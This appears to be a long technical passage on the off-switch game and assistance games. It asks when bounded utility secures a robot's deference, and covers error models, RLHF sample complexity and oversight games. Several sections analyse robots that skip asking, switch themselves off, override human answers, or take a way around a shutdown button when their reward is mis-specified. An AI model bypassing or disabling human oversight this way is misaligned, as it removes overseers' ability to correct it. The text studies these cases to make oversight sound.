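The infinite cases could arise in practice. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that our evidence supports a probability distribution over the future's value that has no defined expectation, much like the Pasadena game. Wilkinson is writing about moral value, not one person's utility, but if a human cared about the future in proportion to its value, a robot that helped her would face the same problem.

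### A human who errs at a fixed rate

Humans are not always rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows well enough what it should do and the toddler does not. They prove that a robot that is certain of U has no reason to defer unless the human is rational. When the robot is uncertain and the human is fallible, whether the robot should defer depends on how uncertain it is and how often the human is wrong.

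Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of deferring for a robot with any belief about U and a human who makes the wrong choice with some probability. They treat her mistakes as the choices of a rational person with the opposite utility function. If she errs at the same rate ε whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth (1 − ε)E[U⁺] − εE[U⁻]. (The last line of their proof gives the general version correctly, but the theorem as printed has her chance of being right about a bad action where her chance of being wrong belongs.) Wängberg and colleagues do not write out Δ in this form, but subtracting the better alternative gives

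Δ = min((1 − ε)E[U⁻] − εE[U⁺], (1 − ε)E[U⁺] − εE[U⁻]).

Rearranging shows that the robot defers as long as ε is no more than the smaller of E[U⁺] and E[U⁻], divided by their sum. In the hotel example, this limit is 8/26, so Rob would still ask Alice if she got up to about 31% of her decisions wrong.

This tolerance shrinks sharply if Rob gives a one in a million chance to the hotel being worth 10⁹ to Alice, perhaps because she might meet someone there who changes her life. That chance adds 1,000 to the expected gain, which becomes 1,018, and the highest error rate at which Rob still asks drops to 8/1,026, or about 0.8%. At an error rate of 1%, booking is worth 1,010 and asking about 1,007.7, so Rob books without asking. Alice's 1% chance of turning down the huge prize lowers the expected value of asking by more than her judgment about ordinary hotels raises it.

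A one-in-a-million chance of −10⁹ has a similar effect in the other direction. The expected loss becomes 1,008, and Rob defers only up to an error rate of 18/1,026, or about 1.8%. Above that rate, Rob switches itself off, because Alice might approve the catastrophe by mistake. Clipping utilities to the original range, so that 10⁹ counts as 60 and −10⁹ as −40, restores the 31% threshold almost exactly in both cases.

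The general formula of Wängberg and colleagues allows different rates for wrongly refusing good hotels and wrongly approving bad ones, and either mistake can stop Rob from deferring when an extreme outcome is possible. If Alice wrongly refuses 1% of good hotels, the refusals lose 10.18 on average once the huge prize is possible. Rob could save at most 8 by asking, so it books without asking even if she would catch every bad hotel. With the catastrophe in place of the prize, wrongly approving 2% of bad hotels loses about 20 on average, more than the 18 that she could gain, so Rob switches itself off even if she never refuses a good one.

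A bound also gives a guarantee that does not depend on the shape of the robot's belief. If no utility exceeds K in absolute value, then E[U⁺] + E[U⁻] cannot exceed K. So if the smaller of the two expectations is at least 8 and K is 60, the robot defers at any error rate up to 8/60, or about 13%. Without a bound, the same minimum of 8 does not guarantee that the robot defers to a human who errs, because a large enough possible gain or loss can bring the tolerable error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

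### Mistakes that become rarer as the stakes grow

The billion-point prize has so much influence because this human is as likely to misjudge it as to misjudge a mediocre hotel. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own model, errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Their "noisily rational" human allows an action worth U points with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 10, she is wrong about 27% of the time when 10 points are at stake, but only about once in 400 times when 60 are at stake.

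For such a human, the average cost of her mistakes has a ceiling, even if utility has none. If an action would gain her u, she wrongly stops it with probability 1/(1 + e^(u/β)), so the expected loss is u/(1 + e^(u/β)). This rises at first, because more is at stake, and then falls, because she is so much less likely to be wrong. It peaks at about 0.28β, when u is about 1.28β. Wrongly allowing an action that would cost her u has the same expected loss. Whatever the robot believes about U, her mistakes therefore cost no more than 0.28β on average, and

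Δ ≥ min(E[U⁺], E[U⁻]) − 0.28β.

This inequality follows from the 2016 paper's formula for her choices, though the paper does not state it. In the hotel example with β = 10, the incentive to defer is at least 8 − 2.8 = 5.2. The one in a million chance of 10⁹ makes no practical difference, because her chance of turning down such a prize is far too small to matter. Even an infinite expected loss does not make the robot switch itself off if the expected gain exceeds 0.28β.

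The paper's own result for this human assumes a Gaussian belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It splits the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply her probability of approving rises with U, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss her overrides would cause if they were unrelated to U. The first is the gain from their dependence on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. Agrawal and colleagues show that the robot defers if and only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With a Gaussian belief that has the same mean and standard deviation as Rob's, 10 and about 29, the robot defers for β up to 42. At β = 42, Alice would wrongly refuse a hotel worth 60 about 19% of the time. A designer could also strengthen the incentive to defer by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell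 and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful.

Whether the proof needs a bound therefore depends on the model of human error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon) criticises the fixed-rate model as unrealistic because the person sometimes minimises her own utility, and proposes two alternatives. In the first, she compares options after Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the utility of each. By the same kind of calculation as before, she then loses at most about 0.24σ of utility on average through her mistakes. In the second, she cannot tell two options apart if their utilities differ by σ or less, and otherwise chooses correctly, so she never loses more than σ.

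The paper also simulates 1,000 humans, each of whom gives the robot 30 noisy comparisons between options before it has to decide. A robot that reduced this evidence to a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. It had no uncertainty about her utility, so it had nothing to gain by deferring to someone whose noisy choices could be wrong. The paper recommends that the robot keep a probability distribution over her utility, even a rough one.

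Their criticism is fair for mistakes of judgment, since most people look harder at a decision when more depends on it. But Neth mentions mistakes that have nothing to do with judgment, such as when people lie or deceive themselves about what they want, or when a noisy channel turns "yes" into "no". Such a channel does not become more accurate when more is at stake. If her answer is reversed with a small probability δ regardless of the stakes, the robot must subtract up to δ times the average absolute value of U from the guarantee above. With δ = 1%, the chance of 10⁹ again takes away 10 points, and Rob goes back to booking without asking. A bound is unnecessary only if the human's error rate falls towards zero fast enough as the stakes rise.

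Wängberg and colleagues' formula multiplies the human's average chance of being right about good actions by the average gain from them. That is correct only if her accuracy among good actions is unrelated to how good they are, and the same goes for bad ones. The paper presents the formula as covering errors that depend on U in any way, which would include those of a noisily rational human. Applied to such a human, the formula would greatly exaggerate what she stands to lose by mistakenly rejecting rare, enormous gains.

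### What the robot will pay for oversight

All of this assumes that asking doesn't lower the human's utility. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything unwelcome, but it would demand so much attention that nobody would use it. If asking does lower the human's utility, a robot that maximises that utility asks only when Δ is greater than the loss. In the hotel example, Rob stops asking if answering lowers Alice's utility by more than 8.

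Benavoli and colleagues add a cost of this kind to their version of the game. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences then never defers, even if she is perfectly rational, because its incentive to defer was exactly zero without the cost, and any positive cost makes it negative. They conclude that a human who values her role as supervisor should not penalise the robot for sending messages. They express the cost as a fraction of the utility of her current option, because utility has no unit of its own.

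Bounded utility puts a cap on the price. Suppose that, with a switched-off robot at 0, U always lies between −L and M. In any one case there is either a gain or a loss, so U⁺/M + U⁻/L is never more than 1, and neither is its average, E[U⁺]/M + E[U⁻]/L. If both expectations were above LM/(L + M), that average would be more than 1. The smaller of them, which is Δ for a perfect human, is therefore at most

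LM/(L + M).

None of the papers discussed so far on this game states this cap, though the algebra is short. For L = 40 and M = 60, the cap is 24. A robot that gives 40% probability to a gain of 60 and 60% to a loss of 40 would give up as much as 24, because E[U⁺] and E[U⁻] are then both 24. No belief within those limits would justify giving up 25. If the human errs at a fixed rate ε below one-half, the cap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so at a 5% error rate it is 21.6.

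The cap is never more than a quarter of the range, and it is always below both L and M. This is a problem for designers who use clipping to make the robot more cooperative. If a designer clipped every loss at −1 and left gains as high as 60, the robot would never give up more than 60/61 of a unit of utility for oversight. A tight lower bound reduces the loss the robot expects from her mistakes, but it also reduces the loss her oversight can prevent. Without bounds there is no cap, and for any amount of utility, some belief would make the robot willing to give it up for oversight.

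*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) splits the cost into a cost of asking and a cost of overseeing. If the robot asks and the human trusts it, they incur the cost of asking and gain nothing. If she steps in, the correction must be worth more than both costs together for them to benefit overall. In the paper's off-switch example, a correction is worth the harm it prevents, so if losses are limited to L, no correction can make up for the two costs when they total more than L.

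### Robots that do not want to know

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 result that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to be worse off for getting free information before a decision. Neth first objects that Good's result needs assumptions that a real robot may not satisfy, and a bound on utility does not help with any of them.

The proof assumes that the robot maximises expected utility. Designers might prefer a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows. Such a robot can have reason to avoid evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading and the robot gives extra weight to that risk. Designers might also want a robot that uses ranges of probabilities when it has too little evidence for exact ones, and such a robot can turn down free information too.

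Good's result also requires the robot to be certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule of conditional probability. Neth doubts that any robot should be certain of this. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a robot will have to approximate it, and a robot that understands its own hardware will know that its updating can go wrong. In earlier work Neth showed that even the slightest doubt of this kind makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. These failures come from how the robot decides and updates, not from unbounded utilities, because Good's theorem already assumes finitely many states and so all utilities are bounded.

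### Misleading signals

Neth's second objection is that the robot sometimes doesn't defer even if everything Good assumed about it holds. Suppose Rob considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely, so it is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking has an expected utility of 40, and deferring to a perfect Alice has 40.5. Rob does better to book if her answer misrepresents her preference more than about 1.2% of the time. This matches the formula for a fixed error rate, which divides the expected loss by the sum of the expected gain and loss, 0.5/(40.5 + 0.5).

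The range of utilities is 100 here, as in Russell's version, where Rob tolerated an error rate of 31%. Only Rob's confidence has changed. As Neth points out, a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, because one can always make Rob more confident.

Neth explains that Rob can always value information and still refuse to defer, because deferring also commits it to doing what the human says. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth a little under 40, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book even if she said no.

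Neth accepts that a robot with a reasonable prior should overrule Alice when it has good evidence that she has misspoken. But the off-switch game was supposed to make robots safe even when their designers could not write down the right objective, and the right prior may be just as hard to write down. A robot with a strange prior would reason in the same way and be just as confident. Neth adapts another of Russell's examples, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident enough that people would approve, and suspects that their answer might mislead it, it goes ahead without asking.

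A bound helps with part of this problem. It keeps a very unlikely but enormous payoff from outweighing the human's judgment, which matters because the tails of a prior are the hardest part for designers to check against evidence. It doesn't help when the robot is wrongly confident about ordinary outcomes.

Neth does not discuss rewarding the robot for asking, but the formula for a fixed error rate shows how large the reward would have to be. If utilities lie between −L and M and the error rate is ε, not deferring can beat deferring by at most ε times the larger of L and M, so a reward of that size would secure deference under every belief. For Neth's Rob, with a 2% error rate, it would be 1.8. Without a bound, no finite reward is enough for every belief. But because the reward is not part of Alice's utility, Rob would sometimes ask when asking wasted her time. The designers would also have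 to know the error rate that Rob assumes and prevent Rob from collecting the reward repeatedly.

### When the robot knows something the human does not

In the original game, the human has all the relevant knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets both players have private information and shows that a robot may then bypass even a perfectly rational human. Its main example has payoffs between −5 and 5.

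A human wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

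If the robot always asks, she learns nothing about the code from being asked. Approving would be worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so she approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff over both versions is 1. The pair does best if the robot runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that the code is new when the robot asks, and she approves only on version 2.0. The crash never happens, and the average payoff rises to 7/4.

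Nobody makes a mistake in this game, and multiplying every payoff by a thousandth would not change how anyone acts. The robot skips the question for one kind of code so that, when it does ask, the human can infer that the code is the other kind. Here, bounding the payoffs limits only the loss from requiring the robot to always ask. That loss is 3/4 in this example, and it can never exceed the range of the payoffs.

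Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything. But only partly closing the information gap can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the robot always asks. When she can see the whole number, the best plan is for the robot to ask about one kind of code and run the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Giving the robot a larger but still limited set of messages can also reduce deference.

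In all of these cases the human does better on average when the robot bypasses her. Garber and colleagues still see a problem, because the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what she cares about. That is a good reason to be wary, but the objection applies to the payoffs, not to the robot's reasoning.

### More rounds, more robots and wrong rewards

The theorem can also fail with small payoffs if the game is changed in other ways. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, a worth −1 and b worth 1. The robot proposes a in the first round, and the human tells it to switch off. The robot correctly concludes that a is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left to find out about b. They fix this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without asking the robot to shut down. If she still tells it to switch off, the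 robot knows that no other action would help her. Freedman and Gleave also note that the robots in their examples mostly pause or ask again, and are unlikely to carry out the action she rejected.

Agrawal and colleagues study several robots that act at the same time. If the utility of two actions together is the sum of their separate utilities, then robots that would each defer alone also defer as a group. They show that groups can stop deferring when utilities combine in other ways. A tight enough bound on the human's total utility prevents the utilities from simply adding. If two actions are worth 40 each and her utility cannot exceed 60, the pair is worth 60 rather than 80. The guarantee for groups then no longer applies, although this does not prove that the robots would bypass her.

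Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, supposes that the programmers may have made an error in the robot's reward function. The robot can choose a safe action worth 1 or a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and only she knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54. Both values are higher than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever she tells it. The error and the −50 outcome occur together 5% of the time, which lowers her expected utility by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so no strategy of hers makes the game worth playing, even with a shutdown command available.

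The robot in this example is willing to learn from her, but nothing she could teach it would change its conclusion. Programming it to obey shutdown commands no matter what it calculates makes the game worth 0.9 to her. But if a robot with the error can find a way around the button, it takes it, and the game is again a losing one for her. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives deference and access to the switch strict priority over a bounded task reward, so the robot puts them first however much it expects to gain from the task.

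## How a bound limits the damage from wrong beliefs and limited data

Rob was right, given what it believed, to book a hotel because of a one in a million chance of a huge prize. Whether the booking was good for Alice depends on how accurate those beliefs were. If her utility is bounded, a small error in Rob's beliefs can cause only a small loss, and a known number of observations is enough to make the error small. Without a bound, neither guarantee holds in general.

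### A small error in belief

The total variation distance d between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is also the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If Rob puts the chance of rain at 31% and the true chance is 30%, then d = 0.01.

Moving a share d of the probability from some outcomes to others changes the average utility by at most d times the largest difference between two outcomes. That difference is the range, M − m, so the robot's estimate of any option's expected utility is off by at most

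(M − m) × d.

The robot picks the option with the highest estimated utility. At worst, it overestimates this option by (M − m)d and underestimates the best one by the same amount, so its choice loses at most 2(M − m)d. For this result to apply in an assistance game, d has to include errors in the robot's beliefs about θ as well as about the world, and m and M have to bound the utility for every θ.

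With a range of 100 and d = 0.01, each estimate is off by at most 1 and the choice loses at most 2. The loss can come very close to this limit. Suppose a beach hotel is worth 100 in good weather and 0 in bad weather, and a city hotel is worth the reverse. Rob puts the chance of good weather at 50.01%, but the true chance is 49.01%. Rob books the beach hotel, which has a true expected utility of 49.01, and loses 1.98 compared with the city hotel's 50.99.

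If utility is unbounded, a probability error of one in a million can cause an arbitrarily large loss. Suppose Rob overlooks a one in a million chance that a booking leads to a catastrophe. Alice loses 1,000 units of utility on average if the catastrophe has utility −10⁹, and a million if it has utility −10¹². Rob can lose her just as much by believing in a prize that does not exist, because he would give up something of real value for it.

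The inequality gives no protection against large errors. When d is at least one-half, 2(M − m)d is at least the whole range, M − m, which is already the most any choice can lose. The block-building robot is in this position when it starts 70% sure of the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fisac calculate that the human's most informative move raises the robot's probability for the right shape from b to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot takes her to be. A robot that starts at 30% therefore reaches at most 46%.

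Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose the robot's model of what happens next is off by 0.01 at every step. After 100 steps, the chance that the model and the world still agree may be as low as 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the reward for each step has a range of 1 and γ = 0.99, the return has a range of 100, and the robot's estimate of a plan's expected return can be off by almost 50. By contrast, a single error of 0.01 about the whole history would change the estimate by no more than 1.

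A limit on the spread of utility can replace the bound, but it gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the average squared distance of utility from a chosen reference level is at most s², both under the robot's beliefs and in truth. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each estimate is off by at most 2s√d. A utility function with a range of 100 always has s ≤ 50 around its midpoint. With s = 50 and d = 0.01, this limit is 10, while the limit from the range is 1. With d = 0.000001, the two limits are 0.1 and 0.0001.

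The condition, however, must hold for the true distribution, not just for the robot's beliefs. A robot can check that its own beliefs have a small spread, but they will pass this check even if the robot has overlooked a catastrophe. A bound on utility limits the spread under every distribution, including the true one.

### Estimating utility from samples

Now suppose that Rob estimates how much Alice enjoys a certain kind of hotel by averaging her ratings of n independent stays. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that such an average is misleading. If every rating lies within a range R, the probability that the average is off by t or more is at most

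2e^(−2nt²/R²).

For a range of 100, an accuracy of 1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives n = 100² × ln 40 / 2, or about 18,400 ratings. A range of 1,000 would require 100 times as many for the same accuracy. Increasing the confidence has a much smaller effect. At a range of 100, reducing the chance of failure from 5% to one in a million raises the number only to about 72,500.

Without a bound, a sample of 18,400 ratings may miss a rare event that largely determines the average utility. If the event has a probability of one in a million, a sample of that size will not include it 98% of the time. If its utility is −10⁹, the true average is then about 1,000 lower than the average of the ratings. Collecting more ratings helps in any given case, but no fixed number is enough for every unbounded utility function.

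Here too, a limit on the spread can provide much of the benefit of a bound. Chebyshev's inequality requires only a finite standard deviation σ. For an accuracy of t, it gives a sample size of σ²/t² divided by the acceptable chance of failure. If σ is 10, 2,000 ratings are enough for an accuracy of 1 at 95% confidence. This is fewer than Hoeffding's inequality requires, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for a much larger spread. But for a failure rate of one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality requires 100 million ratings.

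Rob can avoid most of the extra ratings by using a different estimate. He splits 44,400 ratings into 111 blocks of 400, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Each block's average has at most a 1 in 4 chance of being off by more than 1, and the median can be off by that much only if at least half of the averages are. The number of averages that are off by more than 1 is bounded even if utility is not, so Hoeffding's inequality applies and shows that the median has less than a one in a million chance of being off by more than 1.

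Finite variance is therefore almost as good as a bound for estimating an average, as long as Rob knows a limit on σ. If Rob knows only that σ is finite, Rob can't work out how many ratings to collect. In the example with the catastrophe, σ is about a million, but Rob would estimate a far smaller value from a sample that missed the catastrophe. If utility is integrable but has infinite variance, the average still converges, but with no general guarantee of how quickly.

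### Learning from choices

People seldom report utilities, so a robot usually has to infer them from choices. The standard way to model these choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers one option to another with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the first option's reward minus the second's. This is the same as the model of a noisily rational human in the off-switch game, with β set to 1.

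When the gap is 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time. When it is 10, they pick the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons, and when it is 11, about once in 60,000. A thousand comparisons would probably all go the same way in either case, so they would hardly help a robot tell a gap of 10 from a gap of 11. Estimating a gap to within 1 at 95% confidence takes about 15 comparisons if the gap is near 0 and about 85,000 if it is near 10.

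The robot needs to know how much Alice prefers one outcome to another because it averages over outcomes. Knowing that she prefers free hands to an umbrella and an umbrella to a soaking isn't enough to decide whether she should take the umbrella when it might rain. If she almost always picks the option she prefers, the robot can learn little more from her choices than the order of her preferences.

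*Learning What to Recommend* (2026) gives the formula for this loss of information. A small error in the estimated choice probability produces an error in the estimated gap z that is 2 + e^z + e^(−z) times as large. This factor is 4 when z is 0 and about 22,000 when z is 10. Theorists call its largest value κ. If rewards have a range of R_max, no gap exceeds R_max, so κ is roughly e^(R_max). If rewards are unbounded, κ is infinite, and a guarantee that contains it no longer limits the error.

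The bound has a different role in the Bradley–Terry model than in Hoeffding's inequality. In the Bradley–Terry model, the noise in the person's choices fixes the unit of utility, so a range of 10 means that she picks the worst option over the best about once in 22,000 times. Multiplying her rewards by 10 would describe a more consistent person. In Hoeffding's inequality, the unit is arbitrary, so a utility function with a range of 100 is no harder to estimate than one with a range of 1 when error is measured relative to the range.

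If the gap Δ varies from one pair of options to another, the average number of comparisons needed per pair is proportional to the average of e^Δ. That average is finite if the gaps follow a bell curve but infinite if they have a heavy tail, even if their variance is finite.

Comparing long histories makes the problem worse because the gap can grow with every step. If each of 20 steps can add 1 to the gap, people may prefer the worse history only once in 485 million comparisons. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes an early remedy. It asks people to compare two actions in the same situation, assuming everything afterwards goes as well as possible, so the gap is only the loss from one worse action.

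### Removing the exponential factor

Much of the research on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In online RLHF, the language model keeps producing new pairs during training, so an algorithm can choose which comparisons to request.

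Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this freedom to replace the exponential factor with a power of R_max. Suppose two responses are worth 8 and 10. Against an opponent worth 0, they win 99.97% and 99.995% of the time, so detecting the difference takes a very large number of comparisons. Against an opponent worth 8, they win 50% and 88% of the time. The opponent should therefore be about as good as the responses under test.

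No such opponent is available at first. Chen and colleagues' algorithm trains the model in stages, first against the original model and then against the result of the previous stage. Even against a weak opponent, each stage improves the reward by at least a constant amount, so about R_max stages are enough. Once a response's reward is at most 1 higher than its opponent's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20R_max times its shortfall in the probability of winning. The number of comparisons then grows as R_max⁷.

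Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ improves on the exponential only when R_max is above about 21. At R_max = 10, R_max⁷ is ten million, while e¹⁰ is about 22,000. The algorithm still needs a bound. Chen and colleagues assume that rewards lie between −R_max/2 and R_max/2, and they use R_max to set the number of stages. Their main theorem also assumes that the choice probabilities are linear in known features.

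Their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model support the reasoning about opponents. When one response in each pair always came from the original model, the trained model beat the original 87% of the time after two rounds of training and 89% after three, but the distribution of its rewards hardly changed in the third round. It was already winning so many of the comparisons that further ones provided little new information for training.

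Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some earlier algorithms need exponentially many rounds, so the exponential factor is not just a weakness of the proofs. In one example, three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 0. An algorithm called VPO favours responses whose advantage over a baseline is uncertain. If it starts with the two responses that have zero reward, it keeps comparing them and collects no data showing that the third is better. With probability at least 16%, it stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for e^(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where β is now the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model. If r_max/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

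The true rewards in this example differ by only 1, but the delay depends on r_max, the largest reward the algorithm considers possible. A designer who sets r_max high to be safe can therefore make learning much slower.

Li and Yan's algorithm compares a response from the current version of the model with one from the previous version. Without a drift penalty, its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds, grows as √T multiplied by powers of r_max and of the number of responses. With a penalty, the regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), so the algorithm learns more slowly in exchange for removing the exponential. This rate is T^(2/3) for β = 1, but almost √T for the values of 0.01 to 0.02 that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model. The theorem covers a fixed set of responses to a single prompt, and the algorithm still searches only among reward functions between 0 and r_max.

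Other recent papers improve the dependence on T but keep the exponential. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses an algorithm that acts directly on its current estimate. Its regret grows only with the logarithm of T, but the bound contains a factor of e^(2η), where η = 1/β is the weight on reward relative to the drift penalty.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further and proves, under some conditions, that the total regret of a greedy algorithm stays below a fixed number however long it runs. The conditions imply that no reward exceeds some B in absolute value. The proof uses B to limit the regret from any single mistake to 2B, and to show that training never changes the probability of a response by more than a factor of e^(2ηB), so the algorithm never entirely stops trying any response. With InstructGPT's β of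 0.02 and B = 1, that factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The limit on total regret depends on this factor, so it has little practical meaning when the factor is this large.

Research on bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks an option and sees a payoff, has reduced the effect of κ. In *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025), κ multiplies only a term that grows as the squared logarithm of T, not the main √T term. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) achieves the same for learners that must keep their users' data private, though it requires a known limit on the size of the unknown parameter. The exponential then matters mainly in the early rounds, but this early period can last a long time. If κ is 22,000, √T does not exceed it until after about 480 million rounds.

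This works in the simplest of these problems, where each payoff is a success or a failure, because an option that succeeds 99.97% of the time is almost as good as one that succeeds 99.995% of the time. The learner can therefore ignore differences it cannot detect. A robot that tries to maximize the reward behind the choices can't ignore them, because in the Bradley–Terry model the rewards of those two options may differ by 2 points.

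Another approach is to record how long each person takes to decide, as well as what they choose. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) show that when rewards are linear in known features, this extra data makes the error grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the rewards.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar model, which shows why response times help. While a person is deciding, a running total drifts at a speed equal to the reward gap, plus random noise, and she chooses when it reaches +1/2 or −1/2. The choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley–Terry model, but the gap also equals the average final total divided by the average decision time. A person facing a gap of 11 makes almost the same choices as one facing a gap of 10 but decides about 10% faster. In this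 model, about 77 timed comparisons give the same accuracy as 85,000 untimed ones.

The number of timed comparisons increases with the gap, so a guarantee that covers everyone still needs some limit on rewards. The method also assumes that the robot can separate time spent deciding from time spent reading or being distracted. At a gap of 10, people decide so quickly that these delays could easily hide the difference.

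### Regret in assistance games

The 63% guarantee of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, which assumes rewards between 0 and 1, addresses a different problem, in which the human and the assistant have to learn to work together. The human runs a planning algorithm that chooses strategies for both players, and she follows her half of the plan. The assistant cannot see the plan, so it learns its half by trial and error from the reward, which it sees after every round in this version of the game.

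Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the regret of the pair, measured against the 63% standard, is at most the sum of three terms:

- the planner's own regret;
- the assistant's regret compared with the plan, which grows with the number of times the plan changes;
- δT, where δ is the probability that the plan changes more often than expected.

The last term shows most clearly how the bound is used. If the plan changes too often, the assistant may deviate from it in all T rounds, but because no reward exceeds 1, the loss is at most T. The expected number of changes depends only on the logarithm of 1/δ, so the designers can set δ to 1/T and reduce the term to 1. If rewards were unlimited, no δ above zero would limit the term.

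If the players agree on a code beforehand, the regret grows roughly as √T instead of T^(3/4). The human announces each new plan through a sequence of her own actions. If each player has ten actions, the assistant has 10¹⁰ possible strategies, and the human can name any of them with a sequence of ten actions. The bound on utility also limits the loss from those ten rounds of signalling to 10.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. If each player has ten actions and all the hidden constants are set to 1, they become meaningful only after about 10¹⁵ rounds without a code, or about 10¹⁰ with one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

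Assuming finite variance could not replace the bound in this theorem, because the rewards need not have a variance. The human's preferences can change from round to round in any pattern fixed in advance and need not come from a probability distribution.

### When the AI's values are close to the human's

The robot in an assistance game has the human's utility function, so only its beliefs can be wrong. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead considers an AI whose values may differ from the human's. At each step, the AI either acts on its own or asks, and at the same time the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can correct the action or shut the AI down only if it asks and she is overseeing.

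Their guarantee for imperfect alignment assumes that, for every state and every policy of the AI, its expected return and the human's differ by at most δ. They prove that if the AI gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking, the human gains too. The same reasoning shows that she loses at most 2δ whenever the AI prefers to act. Her value from its acting is at least the AI's value from acting minus δ. The AI values acting at least as much as asking, and its value from asking is at least hers minus δ.

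The total variation result has the same structure. If a robot's beliefs are off by d in total variation, its estimate of each option's value is off by at most (M − m)d. So δ = (M − m)d, and the robot's choice can lose at most 2(M − m)d.

The theorem bounds the difference between two values and allows the values themselves to be unbounded. But in practice, it may be hard to limit the difference without bounding the values. If the AI gives 1% too much weight to something the human cares about, the two values differ by 1% of what that thing is worth, so the difference is bounded only if that worth is bounded.

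A second version of the guarantee assumes that each player's reward for a step is within κ of a shared reward (this κ is unrelated to the one in preference learning). An AI that gains by acting then lowers the human's return by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). Each player's return is within κ/(1 − γ) of the shared return, so the two players' returns differ by at most 2κ/(1 − γ), and doubling this, as in the argument above, gives the limit. For κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 4, so far-sighted agents need very closely matched rewards to keep it small.

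Oversight can also reduce the AI's performance on its original task when the human's corrections are poor. Overman and Bayati show that if each correction loses at most ε compared with what the AI would have achieved on that task, and nobody shuts the AI down, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). In their maze experiment, the human's only correction was a random safe action, and the pair still learned to avoid every violation and finish the task. Both players received the same reward, so δ was 0 and the result does not test the guarantee for imperfect alignment.

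### A population of self-designing AIs

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI programs that design their successors, with humans deciding how much computing power each program's descendants get. Harris calls this amount the program's fitness. Almost the whole population eventually has a fitness close to the highest reachable value, f*, if fitness is bounded and every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a copy of itself that will only ever produce more copies.

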